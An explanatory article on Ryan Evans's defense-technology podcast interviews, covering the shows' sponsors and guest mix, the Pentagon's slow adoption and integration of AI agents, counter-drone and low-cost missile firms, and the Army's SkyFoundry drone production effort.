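# Ryan Evans's podcast interviews on defense technology and AI

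## The two podcasts, their host and who pays for them

Ryan Evans founded War on the Rocks, an American outlet that publishes articles and podcasts on strategy, defense and foreign affairs. He began it as a podcast in 2013 and still hosts that show. From June 2025 to May 2026 he also hosted a second podcast, Cogs of War, about defense technology and the companies that sell it. On the two shows he has interviewed generals, ministers, members of Congress, venture capitalists and weapons makers, often about drones and artificial intelligence.

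Before he went into publishing, Evans worked at think tanks and in the war in Afghanistan. In 2010 and 2011 he was a civilian social scientist in Helmand Province with one of the U.S. Army's Human Terrain Teams, according to his World Policy Conference speaker biography, *Ryan Evans*. InfluenceWatch, a site that profiles media and advocacy groups, wrongly states that he joined the Army. The Human Terrain program sent people with social science training to combat brigades to explain the society around them. Evans is now chief executive of Metamorphic Media, which owns War on the Rocks, and publisher of the *Texas National Security Review*, an academic journal, according to Small Wars Journal's *Ryan Evans*.

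The best account in print of why Evans started War on the Rocks is his 2019 interview with the Bloomberg columnist Tobin Harshaw, *Read This If You Want to Sound Smart on National Security*. Evans said he came home from Afghanistan disappointed with the quality of foreign policy debate and had been learning more from friends who had served. He did no market research. "I just thought it should exist because I knew I would like it," he said. He also called the United States "nearly hopelessly overcommitted" abroad and wanted allies to take on more of the work. The historian Philip Zelikow discussed the same subject with him in *Ryan Evans on 10 Years of War on the Rocks* (Zelikow and Evans, 2023), but War on the Rocks released that half hour of audio with a one-sentence description and no transcript.

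### The main show

The original podcast shares the outlet's name, and its tagline describes "discussions over drinks" with insiders and experts. Play Podcasts' *War on the Rocks* listing had 334 episodes in May 2026, about 220 hours of audio, with a median length of 38 minutes. Podfriend's listing has 335 episodes and Apple Podcasts' has 326. These totals include more than Evans's own interviews. His colleagues Nicholas Danforth and Aaron Stein hosted many episodes in 2023, the show's busiest year, and the feed also carries samples of the outlet's members-only shows.

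A typical Evans episode runs 20 minutes to an hour and has one guest or a panel of up to four. He records many episodes at the War on the Rocks office in Washington, but he also travels to guests. According to Play Podcasts' *War on the Rocks* archive, in 2022 and 2023 he recorded in investor Josh Wolfe's New York office, at Ramstein Air Base in Germany, and on a flight back from Alabama with Gen. CQ Brown, then Air Force chief of staff. He also recorded one episode at a party for almost 200 people that War on the Rocks held alongside a military simulation conference in Orlando.

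Evans regularly covered technology well before it had its own show. Between November 2022 and June 2023 he interviewed Wolfe about investing in defense companies, the chief technology officer of U.S. Central Command about its bets on new equipment, and Chris Brose of the weapons maker Anduril about innovation policy. He also spoke with two financiers about how defense companies raise money, an interview he planned as the first of a series.

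### Cogs of War

Evans announced the second show in *Introducing Cogs of War* (June 3, 2025). He opened with Franklin Roosevelt's 1940 appeal to American factories and argued that the country again faces such a moment but has responded "only lethargically." He complained that most talk about defense technology consists of newsletter roundups and self-congratulation, and he promised hard questions. The podcast is part of a larger project that also includes articles and a newsletter.

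Its stated subject is defense technology and the *defense industrial base*, meaning the companies, factories, suppliers and workers that produce military equipment. Two kinds of company come up repeatedly. *Primes* are large, established contractors, such as Lockheed Martin, that hold the main contracts for major weapons. *New entrants* are younger firms, often backed by venture capital, that are trying to win such contracts. Both depend on *acquisition*, the process by which the Defense Department sets requirements, signs contracts and buys equipment and software. Complaints about that process recur throughout the series.

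The first guest on *Cogs of War* was the Navy Department's chief technology officer, whom Evans interviewed before a live audience in Washington (Evans and Fanelli, 2025, *Moving Fast and Breaking the Status Quo*). By June 8, 2026, the show had released 20 episodes totaling roughly 15 hours, according to its Play Podcasts page. Evans hosted the first 18, though four of the episode descriptions don't name an interviewer. In the eighteenth, on May 14, 2026, he introduced Jonathan Panter, a former naval officer and scholar, as the new host and executive editor (Evans and Panter, 2026, *Meet the New Host of Cogs of War*). Panter conducted the next two interviews, according to CastFox's episode list, and was still the host on August 31 for Chehreh, Dulny and colleagues (2026), *The Quantum Stack and the Countdown to Q-Day*.

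Evans kept hosting the main show. Two weeks after the handover, he interviewed Rose Gottemoeller, a former deputy secretary general of NATO, about relations with Russia. The latest episode that is clearly his is *The Marine Corps' Plan for the Future of Ground Combat* (Morris, Clark and Evans, 2026), from August 26, 2026, with the plan's two architects. He may have hosted later ones. Perry World House's *Michael C. Horowitz Podcast Appearances*, a notice from October 2026, lists an appearance by Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, on a War on the Rocks podcast but doesn't name the interviewer.

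### Sponsors and guests

Harshaw recommended War on the Rocks to his readers in 2019 partly because it ran no advertising, which kept it clear of conflicts of interest in a field full of government contractors. It is no longer free of advertising. By January 2024 the main show was crediting another podcast, *All Quiet on the Second Front*, as a supporter, according to an episode description still available on Winamp.

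Companies can now buy two kinds of spot on the main show, according to War on the Rocks' *Advertising*. One is a 30-second introduction at the start. The other is a "mini episode" of about two minutes in the middle, an edited conversation with a founder or executive that takes the place of ordinary ad copy. It is, in other words, a short paid interview inside an unpaid one. The outlet tells buyers that the show reaches up to 100,000 listeners an episode. (There is no comparable figure for Cogs of War. CastFox estimates 300 to 1,800 listeners for each new episode, but it works from chart positions in Belgium and New Zealand, so the number is worth very little.)

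Eight of the 26 main-show episodes released between August 22, 2025 and May 28, 2026 have a company's name in the credits, either as an advertiser or as host of the event where Evans recorded.

| Date | Guests and subject | Company and its part |
|---|---|---|
| Aug. 22, 2025 | Dara Massicot and Michael Kofman on the Alaska summit and Ukraine | Legion, sponsor |
| Oct. 2, 2025 | A retired British general and a Danish armaments official on European defense | Helsing, host of a London reception |
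| Dec. 18, 2025 | Gen. Xavier Brunson on Korea | Legion, sponsor |
| Feb. 5, 2026 | Three analysts on Iran | Victus Technologies, sponsor |
| Feb. 19, 2026 | Four analysts on China's military purges | Onebrief, sponsor |
| Feb. 27, 2026 | Michael Cadenazzi, assistant secretary of defense for industrial base policy | Altana, host of a live event |
| Apr. 23, 2026 | Michael Kofman on Western defense firms in Ukraine | Leonid Capital Partners, host of a live event |
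| May 12, 2026 | Gen. Frank Donovan on a new Autonomous Warfare Command | NODA, sponsor |

The paying or hosting company does not supply the guest in any of the eight episodes. Several pairings of episode and sponsor look arbitrary, as advertising usually does. For example, an episode on protest in Iran has no obvious connection to its sponsor. But at the live events, as at any trade gathering, I think the host company gets something besides a mention.

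Altana, which sells supply-chain software, hosted the official who oversees industrial policy for the Pentagon, and the topics included supply-chain weakness.

Booz Allen Hamilton, a large contractor that builds and integrates technology for the government, has supported Cogs of War since its first episode, and several of its people have been guests. Its chief executive, Horacio Rozanski, appeared on August 25, 2025, and the interview went out on the main feed a day later as Evans and Rozanski (2025), *Moving at the Speed of War with Horacio Rozanski of Booz Allen*. Tucker Moore of Booz Allen sat on a panel about open-source intelligence that November. On April 15, 2026, Evans spoke with Bryce Pippert of Booz Allen and Matt Cronin of the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz about their companies' new partnership in Cronin, Pippert and Evans (2026), *Why Booz Allen is Partnering With One of the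 World's Most Important...*. A fourth Booz Allen guest, JD Dulny, appeared in August 2026, after Panter had taken over.

Three of the 17 interviews from Evans's time as host included someone from Booz Allen, which funds the show. No other company appears more than once among the guests in the episode descriptions. Three appearances in eight months are hard to explain without the partnership, although Booz Allen is big enough that a show on this subject might have invited its chief executive anyway. The company also has a stake in the start-ups that the show covers. It is tripling its venture capital commitment to as much as $300 million, according to Axios' *Future of Defense*.

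In August 2025, a sponsor credited only as "Legion" advertised secure "agentic AI" for use on isolated government networks. Agentic AI is software that plans and takes a series of actions toward a goal instead of only answering a prompt. The sponsor is very probably Legion Intelligence, because the name, product and customers all match. Legion Intelligence's chief executive, Ben Van Roo, joined a Cogs of War panel on agentic AI in military networks in February 2026.

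James Parker of Leonid was one of the two financiers on the June 2023 episode, almost three years before Leonid Capital Partners provided the venue for the Kofman recording. This is weaker evidence of bought access than when a sponsor later becomes a guest.

Evans also has his own commercial interest. He founded Bedrock Knowledge, a software company whose market runs "from the Fortune 500 to the armed services," according to the War on the Rocks page *Ryan Evans*. Some of the officers he interviews therefore lead the kind of organization Bedrock Knowledge serves.

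War on the Rocks discloses most of this, naming sponsors in the episode descriptions and Booz Allen in the standing description of Cogs of War. But on the main feed, the description of the Rozanski interview omits his company's support for Cogs of War, and the description of the February panel omits Legion's earlier sponsorship. Evans may have mentioned either point in the audio.

The closest thing to a published policy on funders is a passage in the launch announcement. Evans wrote that "War on the Rocks retains ultimate editorial control" and that Booz Allen also considers this independence a priority. He added that the company's expertise would help as the two "collaborate to uncover critical, often underexplored, topics." Together, these statements leave the final decision with War on the Rocks but give Booz Allen some say in what the show covers. War on the Rocks' *Editorial Guidelines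 for Pitching and Submitting* and *Contribute to Cogs of War* both bar submissions from public relations firms, but those rules apply to articles, not to the choice of podcast guests.

The choice of guests leans heavily toward industry. In 11 of the 17 Cogs of War interviews under Evans, every guest came from a company or an investment firm. Guests on the other six included officials, a congressman, an acquisition adviser, university researchers and members of a think tank commission. No guest came from an arms control group or a government audit office. The sponsorship may have contributed to this, but a show about defense companies would interview many people from those companies whoever paid for it. Evans also said he and Booz Allen shared a conviction that the American defense industry needs "urgent renewal," so the host and sponsor agreed on this before the first recording.

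None of this shows that Evans softened a question, and some evidence suggests he didn't. The Kofman episode, recorded at an event that a defense financier hosted, is about why Western defense technology often fails in Ukraine. A March 2026 panel of counter-drone companies includes what the show calls a "rant from Ryan" about firms that exaggerate their value there. A proper test would require transcripts, to compare the questions he asks guests from sponsors with those he asks everyone else.

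### The written record

The audio of the interviews is public, but full transcripts are scarce. War on the Rocks has published official ones for only some episodes, including a December 2022 conversation with Lt. Gen. Brian Robinson and *Gen. David H. Berger on the Marine Corps of the Future*. Guests' institutions occasionally post their own. The U.S. Marine Corps' *War On The Rocks* (2023), a transcript of an interview with Gen. Eric Smith, begins with a tag for silence and keeps the speakers' "uh"s, which suggests that software produced it. Machine transcripts of this kind get names and technical terms wrong and can assign a sentence to the wrong speaker, so quotations from them should be checked against the audio. For most episodes the only text is the *episode description*, a short notice published with the recording. It is good evidence of who appeared and how the show wanted to present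 the conversation, but poor evidence of what anyone said. For instance, the description of an October 2025 panel of missile makers ends with the question "Can they deliver?", but readers cannot tell from it whether Evans asked the three executives that question.

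## Getting AI into military use: the question of speed

Most of Evans's interviews about military software are about delay. It takes a long time for the armed forces to find a new tool, buy it, connect it to their existing systems and get people to use it. Evans has interviewed guests who work on each of these stages. The episode descriptions give little of the guests' reasoning, so this section relies mainly on articles they wrote and events where they spoke.

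### Finding a tool

In November 2022, Schuyler Moore became the first chief technology officer of U.S. Central Command (CENTCOM), the headquarters for American operations in the Middle East, according to CENTCOM's *Schuyler Moore, Driving a Culture of Innovation* (2023). Evans interviewed her in March 2023 for the War on the Rocks episode *Central Command's Big Technology Bets*. The episode's one-sentence description is about the command's plans to win the next war with "new and exciting technology."

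In June 2024 Evans brought her back with Justin Fanelli, who holds the same title at the Department of the Navy. In the description of Fanelli, Moore and Evans (2024), *CTO’ing in the Defense Department with Schuyler Moore and Justin Fanelli*, he wrote that more and more military organizations had chief technology officers and asked a more basic question this time, which was what these officers did.

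Both guests answered that question three months later at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, which published the transcript as *AI and Advanced Technologies in the Fight* (2024). Moore said that a chief technology officer in industry usually pushes one technology forward, while she had dozens. She advised her commander on what to test and where to invest, and helped teams that were already doing good work. She also tried unfamiliar tools and processes first, so the rest of the command didn't have to discover the early problems. Then she handed the tool over. "I am not the user," she said. She looked mainly for things that could be working within 12 months, which favored software.

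Much of the testing took place in Digital Falcon Oasis, a series of exercises on a 90-day cycle. Staff tried software and told the engineers where it broke, and the engineers brought a better version to a later exercise. Moore counted a tool as finished only when a user said it saved time or made them safer or more effective.

In the U.S. military, combatant commands such as Moore's run operations, while the services (the Army, Navy and so on) train and equip the forces. So Moore could test a tool and recommend it, but a lasting purchase generally depended on a service. She said her command could offer the services realistic market research, with real users, real conditions and some idea of what the contract should contain. Fanelli was closer to the funding, since he reported to the Navy Department's chief information officer on strategy and was also technical director of an office that carries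 out programs. Even so, when the moderator asked about their roles, neither claimed the power to order a ship or unit to adopt anything. Their Army counterpart, Alex Miller, described himself as a facilitator.

Evans interviewed Fanelli alone in June 2025. The episode's description opens with "Innovation adoption is a contact sport," a line that is evidently Fanelli's, and doesn't explain it. Fanelli had said at the CSIS event that developers should be "shoulder-width away" from the people with the problem, "not an email away." He probably means contact between engineers and users, though the line could also refer to the resistance people meet when they try to change a Navy process.

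### Buying it

A tool that does well in a trial still needs a contract. Bonnie Evangelista spent seven years trying to speed up purchases for Army cyber defense and then for the Pentagon's AI offices. When Evans interviewed her in July 2025, she was advising the team rewriting the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government's purchasing rulebook. *Solving the Pentagon's Acquisition Puzzle* (Evangelista and Evans, 2025) is premised on a "fundamental mismatch" between the agile purchasing the Pentagon says it wants and how its bureaucracy behaves.

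Seven months later, Evangelista (2026) gave her own explanation in *The Greatest Threat to Acquisition Transformation Is Fear*, which blames incentives more than rules. Officials may face an audit or a congressional hearing if a purchase visibly fails, but almost no consequences if it arrives years late, so a sensible official adds another review. Her example is a mobile kit of hardware and software for Army cyber teams, which her group took from concept to production in nine months, five years sooner than planned. The old pace returned after the people behind the kit burned out or moved to other posts, although no law or authority had changed.

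Evangelista is not a neutral source. She writes that she left the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office after being labeled reckless, and the kit is a single case from her own team. Her outside evidence comes from the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, which found that major programs now take more than 11 years on average to field something, up from about eight. But major programs include ships and aircraft, so the average is weak evidence about software. She also says the auditors' complaint about slow, one-step-at-a-time development applies to programs outside the special purchasing route for software. Software may therefore be doing somewhat better than her article suggests.

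She would require managers to treat each delay as a decision and justify it in writing. When a risk they had approved went wrong, the blame would move up to them. She has since returned to the Pentagon as a senior adviser on acquisition policy. "We need more authority at lower levels," she told a luncheon audience in February 2026, according to GovCIO Media's *Pentagon Leaders Must Give ‘Top Cover’ for Risk-Taking, DOW Official Says*.

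Whitney McNamara and Stephen Rodriguez want to change what the Pentagon buys as well as how it buys. They worked on an Atlantic Council commission on "software-defined warfare," the idea that armed forces should build their equipment around software they can update quickly. The description of Evans, McNamara and Rodriguez (2025), *The Future of Software-Defined Warfare*, opens with the question of how to make policy with technical directors, military officials and competing companies all in the room. According to a second-hand account in Quitugua (2025), *Friction, Fog, and Failure in a Software-Defined Force*, the guests stressed people and process as much as technology in their answers, and they considered existing purchasing too slow and fragmented for software that needs constant updates.

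*Atlantic Council Commission on Software-Defined Warfare* (McNamara, Modigliani and Nurkin, 2025) recommends that officials buy commercial software by default and need extra approval to do anything else. It also recommends standard interfaces for new systems, so that different suppliers' products can exchange data. The commission's industry members included a Booz Allen executive and the heads of several companies that would gain from a commercial default. The recommendation may still be right, but a panel of government programmers might have made a different one.

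Horacio Rozanski, chief executive of the show's sponsor, Booz Allen, gave Evans the integrator's view in August 2025. An integrator fits technologies, often from several companies, into something a customer can use. According to the episode description, whoever can turn breakthrough technology into usable capability "at speed and scale" will win, whatever the size of their budget. In Evangelista's account, speed depends on what the government rewards, while in the Rozanski episode it depends more on work that the government can hire a company to do. Both can be true, since a contractor can't start until an official signs. But Evangelista's kit should worry an integrator, because a capable team delivered quickly and that speed was lost when the team left.

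### Connecting it: the agentic AI panel

Evans turned to the next stage on February 24, 2026, in *Agentic AI and the Pentagon’s Integration Challenge* (Brown, Kandasamy and colleagues, 2026). His three guests each run a company they co-founded: Ben Van Roo of Legion Intelligence, Jags Kandasamy of Latent AI and Aaron Brown of Lumbra AI. Legion Intelligence very probably sponsored the main show earlier, and Kandasamy also sat on the Atlantic Council commission.

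The description opens with the questions of what it means to give AI "agency" and what it takes to make such systems work on real military networks. Without a transcript, we cannot tell how Evans asked the first question or whether anyone answered it. The description lists four practical subjects: running agents where communications fail, shrinking models to fit field devices, coordinating agents across separate systems, and buying all this fast enough to be useful. It leaves out who approves an agent's actions.

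A made-up example shows why each of these can make an agent fail even if it worked well in a demonstration. Suppose a logistics officer asks an agent to find out why a battalion's trucks are out of action and to order the missing parts. The agent has to read maintenance records, look up part numbers, check the stock at several depots and place an order. In the demonstration, everything is on one fast network and the vendor has tidied the data.

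Many agents depend on a large model in a distant data center and contact it at each step. An enemy will try to jam that link. Quitugua, a former Marine pilot who now works in cybersecurity, warns that logins fail and data goes stale without a steady connection. If the truck agent loses its link after checking the stock, it may reconnect an hour later and order parts that another unit has already taken.

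**Models too large for field devices.** The obvious remedy is to run the model on a device in the field, such as a laptop or a vehicle's computer. A large model won't fit, so engineers compress it, for instance by storing its numbers less precisely, which usually makes it less accurate. Jake Steckler, who served as an Army aviation officer, reports in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (2026), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, that the best object-detection models for drones perform roughly 30 percent worse on field devices than in the laboratory. That figure doesn't apply to an agent that handles documents and orders, but small losses in accuracy matter a great deal for any agent because it takes many steps. If the truck agent gets each of ten steps right 95 percent of the time, and its errors are independent, it completes the whole job about 60 percent of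 the time. At 90 percent per step, that falls to 35 percent.

An AI agent with a good model and a working network link still can't order parts through a database it can't open. Military organizations built many of their systems separately, with different formats and access rules, and McNamara and colleagues count these silos among the department's main problems. The agent needs a technical connection to each system and permission from its owner. Even then, the data may be poor. In 2024 the manager of an Army AI project described the service's data as "spread out all over the place" and unlabeled, according to Steckler.

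Steckler points out that AI developers work in cycles of weeks, while the Pentagon's purchasing process suits programs that last twenty years. A model can be out of date before the contract is complete. A single purchase also isn't enough, because someone has to update an AI agent whenever a database it relies on changes.

The remedies also conflict with each other. A compressed model on a laptop can keep running when the network goes down, but it can't check the depots' stock. An agent connected to every depot is more useful while the network is up, but it loses more of its capability when the network fails.

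### Whether integration is the main obstacle

The panel's description calls integration, more than building smart models, "the real challenge." This view serves the interests of founders who sell agents to the military, but at least one customer shares it. According to GovCIO Media's *Pentagon Officials Say Agentic AI Success Hinges on Data Integration*, the Army's chief data and analytics officer said in 2026 that speed depended less on having the best algorithm than on how easily an agent fits into existing work.

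Steckler's account of Maven, the targeting software that the U.S. military used in its war with Iran, provides some of the best evidence for the founders. An official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency said that computer vision had raised the number of targets the military could process from fewer than 100 a day to 1,000, and that adding Anthropic's language model, Claude, and simplifying the operators' work had raised it to 5,000. For that last increase, the military put an existing model into a platform that officers already used. These figures come from an official and measure pace, not accuracy or military success. Maven had also been in development since 2017, so the military added Claude after years of groundwork that a start-up's agent usually won't have.

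Steckler calls integration "possibly the most challenging" of his eight barriers, and he also expects it to outlast most of the others. He argues that a major war with China would remove a lot of bureaucracy, but that fitting new tools into the force at scale would still be complicated.

Steckler uses the word "integration" more broadly, to include training, doctrine, the choice of which command controls a tool, and whether troops trust it. During the U.S. Navy's fighting with the Houthis in 2024, the captain of a warship put off installing an AI software update because of uncertainty about using the system in combat. The problem was trust, and better links and smaller models would not have changed the captain's mind, at least not without training to go with them. The panel's description mentions "operational workflows," so the founders may have covered some of this, but three of its four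 listed subjects are engineering problems and the fourth is purchasing.

Steckler's paper limits the founders' claim in other ways. He puts technical problems first, because a tool that doesn't work isn't worth integrating. Politics can also stop a tool that does work. In 2026, for example, Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out over the use of AI in domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. He would also keep some of the slowness. In May 2025 the Pentagon ordered cuts of nearly 74 percent to its testing office's staff and 80 percent to its budget, and he thinks such deep cuts could discourage adoption, since soldiers won't rely on tools they don't trust. His main case is autonomous drones, which he chose partly because they are so hard. He expects software-only tools to be simpler to build and spread, so his paper is indirect evidence about the kind of agent that orders truck parts.

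CSIS's *Lost in Definition* points out that buyers and sellers don't agree on what an agent is, a problem that arises before integration. It compares leading companies' definitions on seven features, including memory, planning and learning. Only autonomy is common to all of them, and the companies differ even on what counts as autonomous. IBM and OpenAI exclude chatbots, for example, while McKinsey seems to count them as rudimentary agents. If a contract asks only for "agentic capabilities," the Pentagon could receive little more than a chatbot or a system with more autonomy than it expected, and its testers wouldn't know which standard to apply. CSIS doesn't cite a purchase where this happened, but the worry is plausible because sellers write the definitions.

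CSIS also addresses approval, which the panel's description leaves out. It wants agencies to classify each system by what it can start on its own, what needs a person's consent and who is responsible when it acts. The founders' four obstacles are all reasons an agent might not work, but CSIS is more worried about an agent that does, because fitting smoothly into a headquarters can itself make it a risk. In the brief's hypothetical example, a planning assistant changes how a staff works, reduces debate over the options and leaves nobody sure who answers for a bad plan.

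Evans had already discussed retiring tools in a 2025 interview with Miller, the Army's chief technology officer. The interview was mainly about countering drones, but Miller also argued for "the courage to shut down what no longer works," according to the episode page for War on the Rocks' *Moving Fast and Breaking Things* (2025). The Army was slow to shut down its program pairing Apache helicopters with Shadow drones, which began in 2014, as recounted by Steckler, whose squadron flew them. The Shadows took too long to launch and couldn't handle the wind and rain that the Apaches could, and units started leaving them behind when they deployed. The Army kept the program until 2025, after spending hundreds of millions of dollars on it.

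## Whether companies can deliver: drones, missiles and chips

In several interviews, Evans discusses whether weapons such as the Shadow drone work in a real war, and whether the companies that make them can produce enough before the money runs out.

### Performance in combat

On March 19, 2026, Evans interviewed executives from AeroVironment, Epirus and Hidden Level, which sell defenses against drones. One was Andy Lowery, chief executive of Epirus, whose Leonidas weapon disables a drone's electronics with microwaves, according to Arena Magazine's *Principals*. The description of *Countering Drones and the Pace of Modern War* (Cole, Garrity and colleagues, 2026) advertises the "rant" in which Evans criticized companies that exaggerate what they do for Ukraine, but the description doesn't name the companies.

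Companies have a reason to exaggerate, because "Used in Ukraine" helps sell a weapon to buyers who can't easily check. A firm can use the phrase whether it sent a dozen drones for a trial or has a Ukrainian brigade reordering every month. Reorders would be much better evidence. In The War Zone's *Critical Weapons Development Lessons From Ukraine Are Not Being Learned*, Fairlamb, an investor whose fund backs military start-ups, raised a related concern that foreign firms take Ukrainian innovations and claim them as their own.

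AeroVironment, one of the companies on Evans's panel, has a stronger case than most that it can deliver. It makes the Switchblade, a small drone that circles until its operator picks a target and then dives into it. Losey (2025), in *AeroVironment eyes new factory, drone launches for Switchblade*, calls it a vital weapon in Ukraine's arsenal, though the article is about a factory and does not study combat results.

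Five weeks after the panel, the main show released a more analytical discussion of the same complaint, recorded at the event that Leonid hosted. The guest was Michael Kofman, a Carnegie Endowment analyst who often visits the front. According to its description, *Why Do Many Western Defense Tech Firms Struggle in Ukraine?* (Kofman and Evans, 2026) covers poor implementation, weak feedback loops, and designs that don't match the battlefield.

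Hvylya's *15 soldiers per kilometer*, a transcript of a different conversation between the two men from the same month, helps explain the design problem. Kofman told Evans that strike videos mislead people by showing one first-person-view (FPV) drone, which a pilot steers by its video feed, killing one soldier. In practice it often takes several drones to kill one person, 15 or more to stop a well-protected armored vehicle, and 30 or more for many tanks, because some drones never arrive and others miss. A company that builds an expensive drone on the assumption that each one will hit is making the same mistake as the videos' viewers, and a unit that receives twenty of them may not stop a single tank.

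Weak feedback makes a bad design hard to fix because the fighting changes so quickly. Kofman said Ukraine began 2025 with big advantages in drones and ended the year at rough parity with Russia. If the Russians learn to jam the frequency a Western drone uses, a manufacturer with engineers near the front can hear about it from the crew within days, while one overseas may not hear for months. By the time the overseas manufacturer's fix arrives, the jamming has changed again. Poor implementation, such as too little training or no spare parts, makes this worse because crews stop using the drone and the company then gets no feedback.

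Latvia's government is trying to shorten this loop, and Evans had already interviewed Uģis Norītis, a senior defense official, there in July 2025. Latvia tests equipment at the front in Ukraine, has its military lead the prototyping, and wants to open its drone ranges to companies from allied countries, according to the description on Play Podcasts. In *Inside Ukraine's Battlefield Innovation Loop* (Buchatskiy and Honcharuk, 2026), a written interview that Cogs of War ran later, two analysts in Kyiv discuss how Ukrainian firms turn reports from the front into new designs.

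Implementation is a problem for American forces too. In the summer of 2026, Evans interviewed six marines who had set up a training system for FPV attack drones. According to War on the Rocks, the Marine Corps had owned almost none of these drones the previous fall.

Alex Miller, the Army's chief technology officer, told Evans in October 2025 that he wanted industry to retire tools that no longer work, collaborate more closely across companies and bring "sharper focus," according to the description on Podfriend. He also drew on what the Army had learned from fighting roadside bombs. The description doesn't explain why collaboration matters, but Kofman's account of Ukraine's air defenses suggests a reason. Ukraine combines data from many sensors and passes it to machine-gun teams, interceptor drones, short-range missiles, helicopters and aircraft. No single product does all of that, so a radar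 that can't share targets with another company's weapon provides only part of the defense the Army needs.

### Missiles and the cost of a long war

On October 23, 2025, Evans interviewed executives from three new entrants that want to make missiles cheaply: Ethan Thornton of Mach Industries, Sean Pitt of Castelion and Steve Milano of Anduril. Thornton dropped out of MIT as a freshman to start his company, according to Epstein, in *How to quickly deter China from invading Taiwan*. The description of the episode, *Missiles and the Math of Modern Warfare* (Evans, Milano and colleagues, 2025), starts from the premise that the United States lacks "magazine depth," or enough missiles in stock to keep firing through a long war. The three companies aim for costs "orders of magnitude lower than the primes," which, taken literally, means a hundredth of the primes' costs or less.

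Simple arithmetic shows why price matters so much. In *Balancing Drones, Carriers, and the Future of Defense Tech*, Kosloff describes a force that uses $3 million missiles to shoot down $15,000 drones. Hvylya's transcript gives a figure of 600 to 800 attack drones for a heavy Russian night. (Hvylya attributes that passage to Evans, but it reads like part of Kofman's answer.) A defender with $3 billion to spend could buy 1,000 of these missiles. Firing one at each of 600 drones a night, and never missing, the defender would run out on the second night.

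| Price of each missile | Missiles for $3 billion | Heavy nights until they run out |
|---|---|---|
| $3,000,000 | 1,000 | Less than 2 |
| $300,000 | 10,000 | About 17 |
| $30,000 | 100,000 | About 167 |

At the top price, the defender spends $1.8 billion a night against drones that cost the attacker $9 million. Missiles used for attack present the same problem, because the more they cost and the longer they take to replace, the less time a force can keep fighting.

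Ukraine uses guns and cheap interceptor drones against most attack drones and needs its American-made Patriot missiles to stop ballistic missiles, which fly much faster. Kofman told Evans that nothing costing "like 10 grand" would stop those. Low-cost missiles can therefore replace only some of the expensive ones, which are also scarce. He said the United States and its Gulf partners had probably fired more Patriot interceptors in just over a month of war with Iran than Ukraine had in its entire war. He had also seen Germany offer Ukraine five interceptors if other allies found about 30.

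A cheap missile may also be less accurate, so cost per hit is a better measure than cost per missile. A missile that costs a tenth as much and hits half as often still gives five times as many hits for the money. But it could fail completely against a target it can't reach or penetrate.

Production capacity is a separate limit. Milano also appeared on the Mitchell Institute's *Podcast Episode 217*, which contrasts the few hundred munitions built each month with the tens of thousands that a major air campaign would use. Cheaper munitions won't close that gap unless there are also enough factories and rocket motors to build them.

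The best answer to the description's closing question, "Can they deliver?", would be a count of missiles that have reached the armed forces, with the price the government paid for each. In April 2026, six months after the panel, Anduril's chief strategy officer, Chris Brose, still described American stockpiles as thin, according to the Hoover Institution's *Anduril’s Chris Brose Fighting Next War* (2026). He blamed past purchasing choices, limited industrial capacity and a lack of competition. As an executive at a new entrant, Brose has an interest in blaming a lack of competition, but the Iran war gave that explanation some support. A speaker on ChinaTalk's *WarTalk* pointed out that the United States had plenty of bombs left but didn't want to send pilots close enough to drop them. He wanted a large stock of cheap missiles that aircraft could fire from a safe distance.

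In June 2025, Evans interviewed John Clark of Lockheed Martin, partly about how an established company can cut costs. That August he spoke with Joe Musselman, who had assembled the founding team of Union, a munitions start-up.

### SkyFoundry and the supply of parts

Rep. Pat Harrigan of North Carolina introduced the SkyFoundry Act to have the government make drones itself, and Congress folded it into its annual defense law. He went on Cogs of War on February 4, 2026, to explain it. According to the episode description, the law authorizes a government-run facility that could make one million small drones a year without Chinese parts. Harrigan and Evans also discussed the tradeoffs of government production and how private vendors would fit in.

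Harrigan's case rests on a real shortage. In August 2026, the United States still made millions fewer drones a year than Ukraine, according to *Ukraine's battlefield drone experience heads to America* (Udinmwen, 2026). The main objection is that a state factory could hold back private companies that innovate faster. Schadlow made that argument in *Commercial Innovation, Not Government Production, Will Win Drone War* while the bill was before Congress, and warned that it could undercut the industry's dynamism.

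The Army had started before the law passed. In October 2025 its vice chief of staff, Gen. James Mingus, promised 10,000 drones a month "by this time next year, if not more," according to DefenseScoop, a news site on military technology. Schere (2025), *Army's initial sprint to produce 10,000 drones a month won't require MILCON*, gives a matching initial goal of 120,000 a year. Kofman estimates that Ukrainian forces use 6,000 to 8,000 FPV drones a day. At that rate, a month of SkyFoundry production would have lasted them less than two days, and Harrigan's million a year would have lasted four to six months.

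The Army planned to split the work among its depots. Rock Island in Illinois would print the frames and propellers, Tobyhanna in Pennsylvania would make motors and electronics, and Red River in Texas would make batteries and assemble the drones, according to Military Times' *Army’s big drone ambition runs into the hard part* (2025). The Army expected one printer to produce up to 60 small drones an hour for less than $100 each. At that rate, one printer running continuously could meet a month's quota in about a week, which suggests that printing would not be the bottleneck.

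Within two months of Harrigan's interview, the plan had changed. Rich Martin, who manages the Army's supply chain, called SkyFoundry "100 percent a commercial partnership" in Aviation Today's *Army’s SkyFoundry Plan To Build Own Cheap Drones Has ‘Evolved’* (2026). He said the idea that the Army alone would make all the drones the country needs was "probably a bad narrative," and admitted that the country as a whole couldn't yet make that many. In March the Army had also hired a private company, Hadrian, to set up a parts factory at Red River, according to the U.S. Army's *Army accelerates advanced manufacturing with contracting award at Red River* (2026).

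The Army then shifted its own work from whole drones to components, according to Defense Daily's *Army Rapidly Boosting UAS Component Production At Tobyhanna*. It opened a motor line at Tobyhanna on June 30, 2026. Two of the first motors powered a drone that set an endurance record of 521 minutes, according to DCMA, the Pentagon agency that oversees contracts. The flight suggests the motors are well made, but it doesn't show that the depot can mass-produce them. Depot officials say the line can make more than 500,000 motors a year, according to Scranton Chamber's *Tobyhanna Army Depot expands drone manufacturing capabilities*. Most small drones have four motors, so that is enough for about 125,000 drones a year. This would cover the Army's initial goal and about an eighth of Harrigan's.

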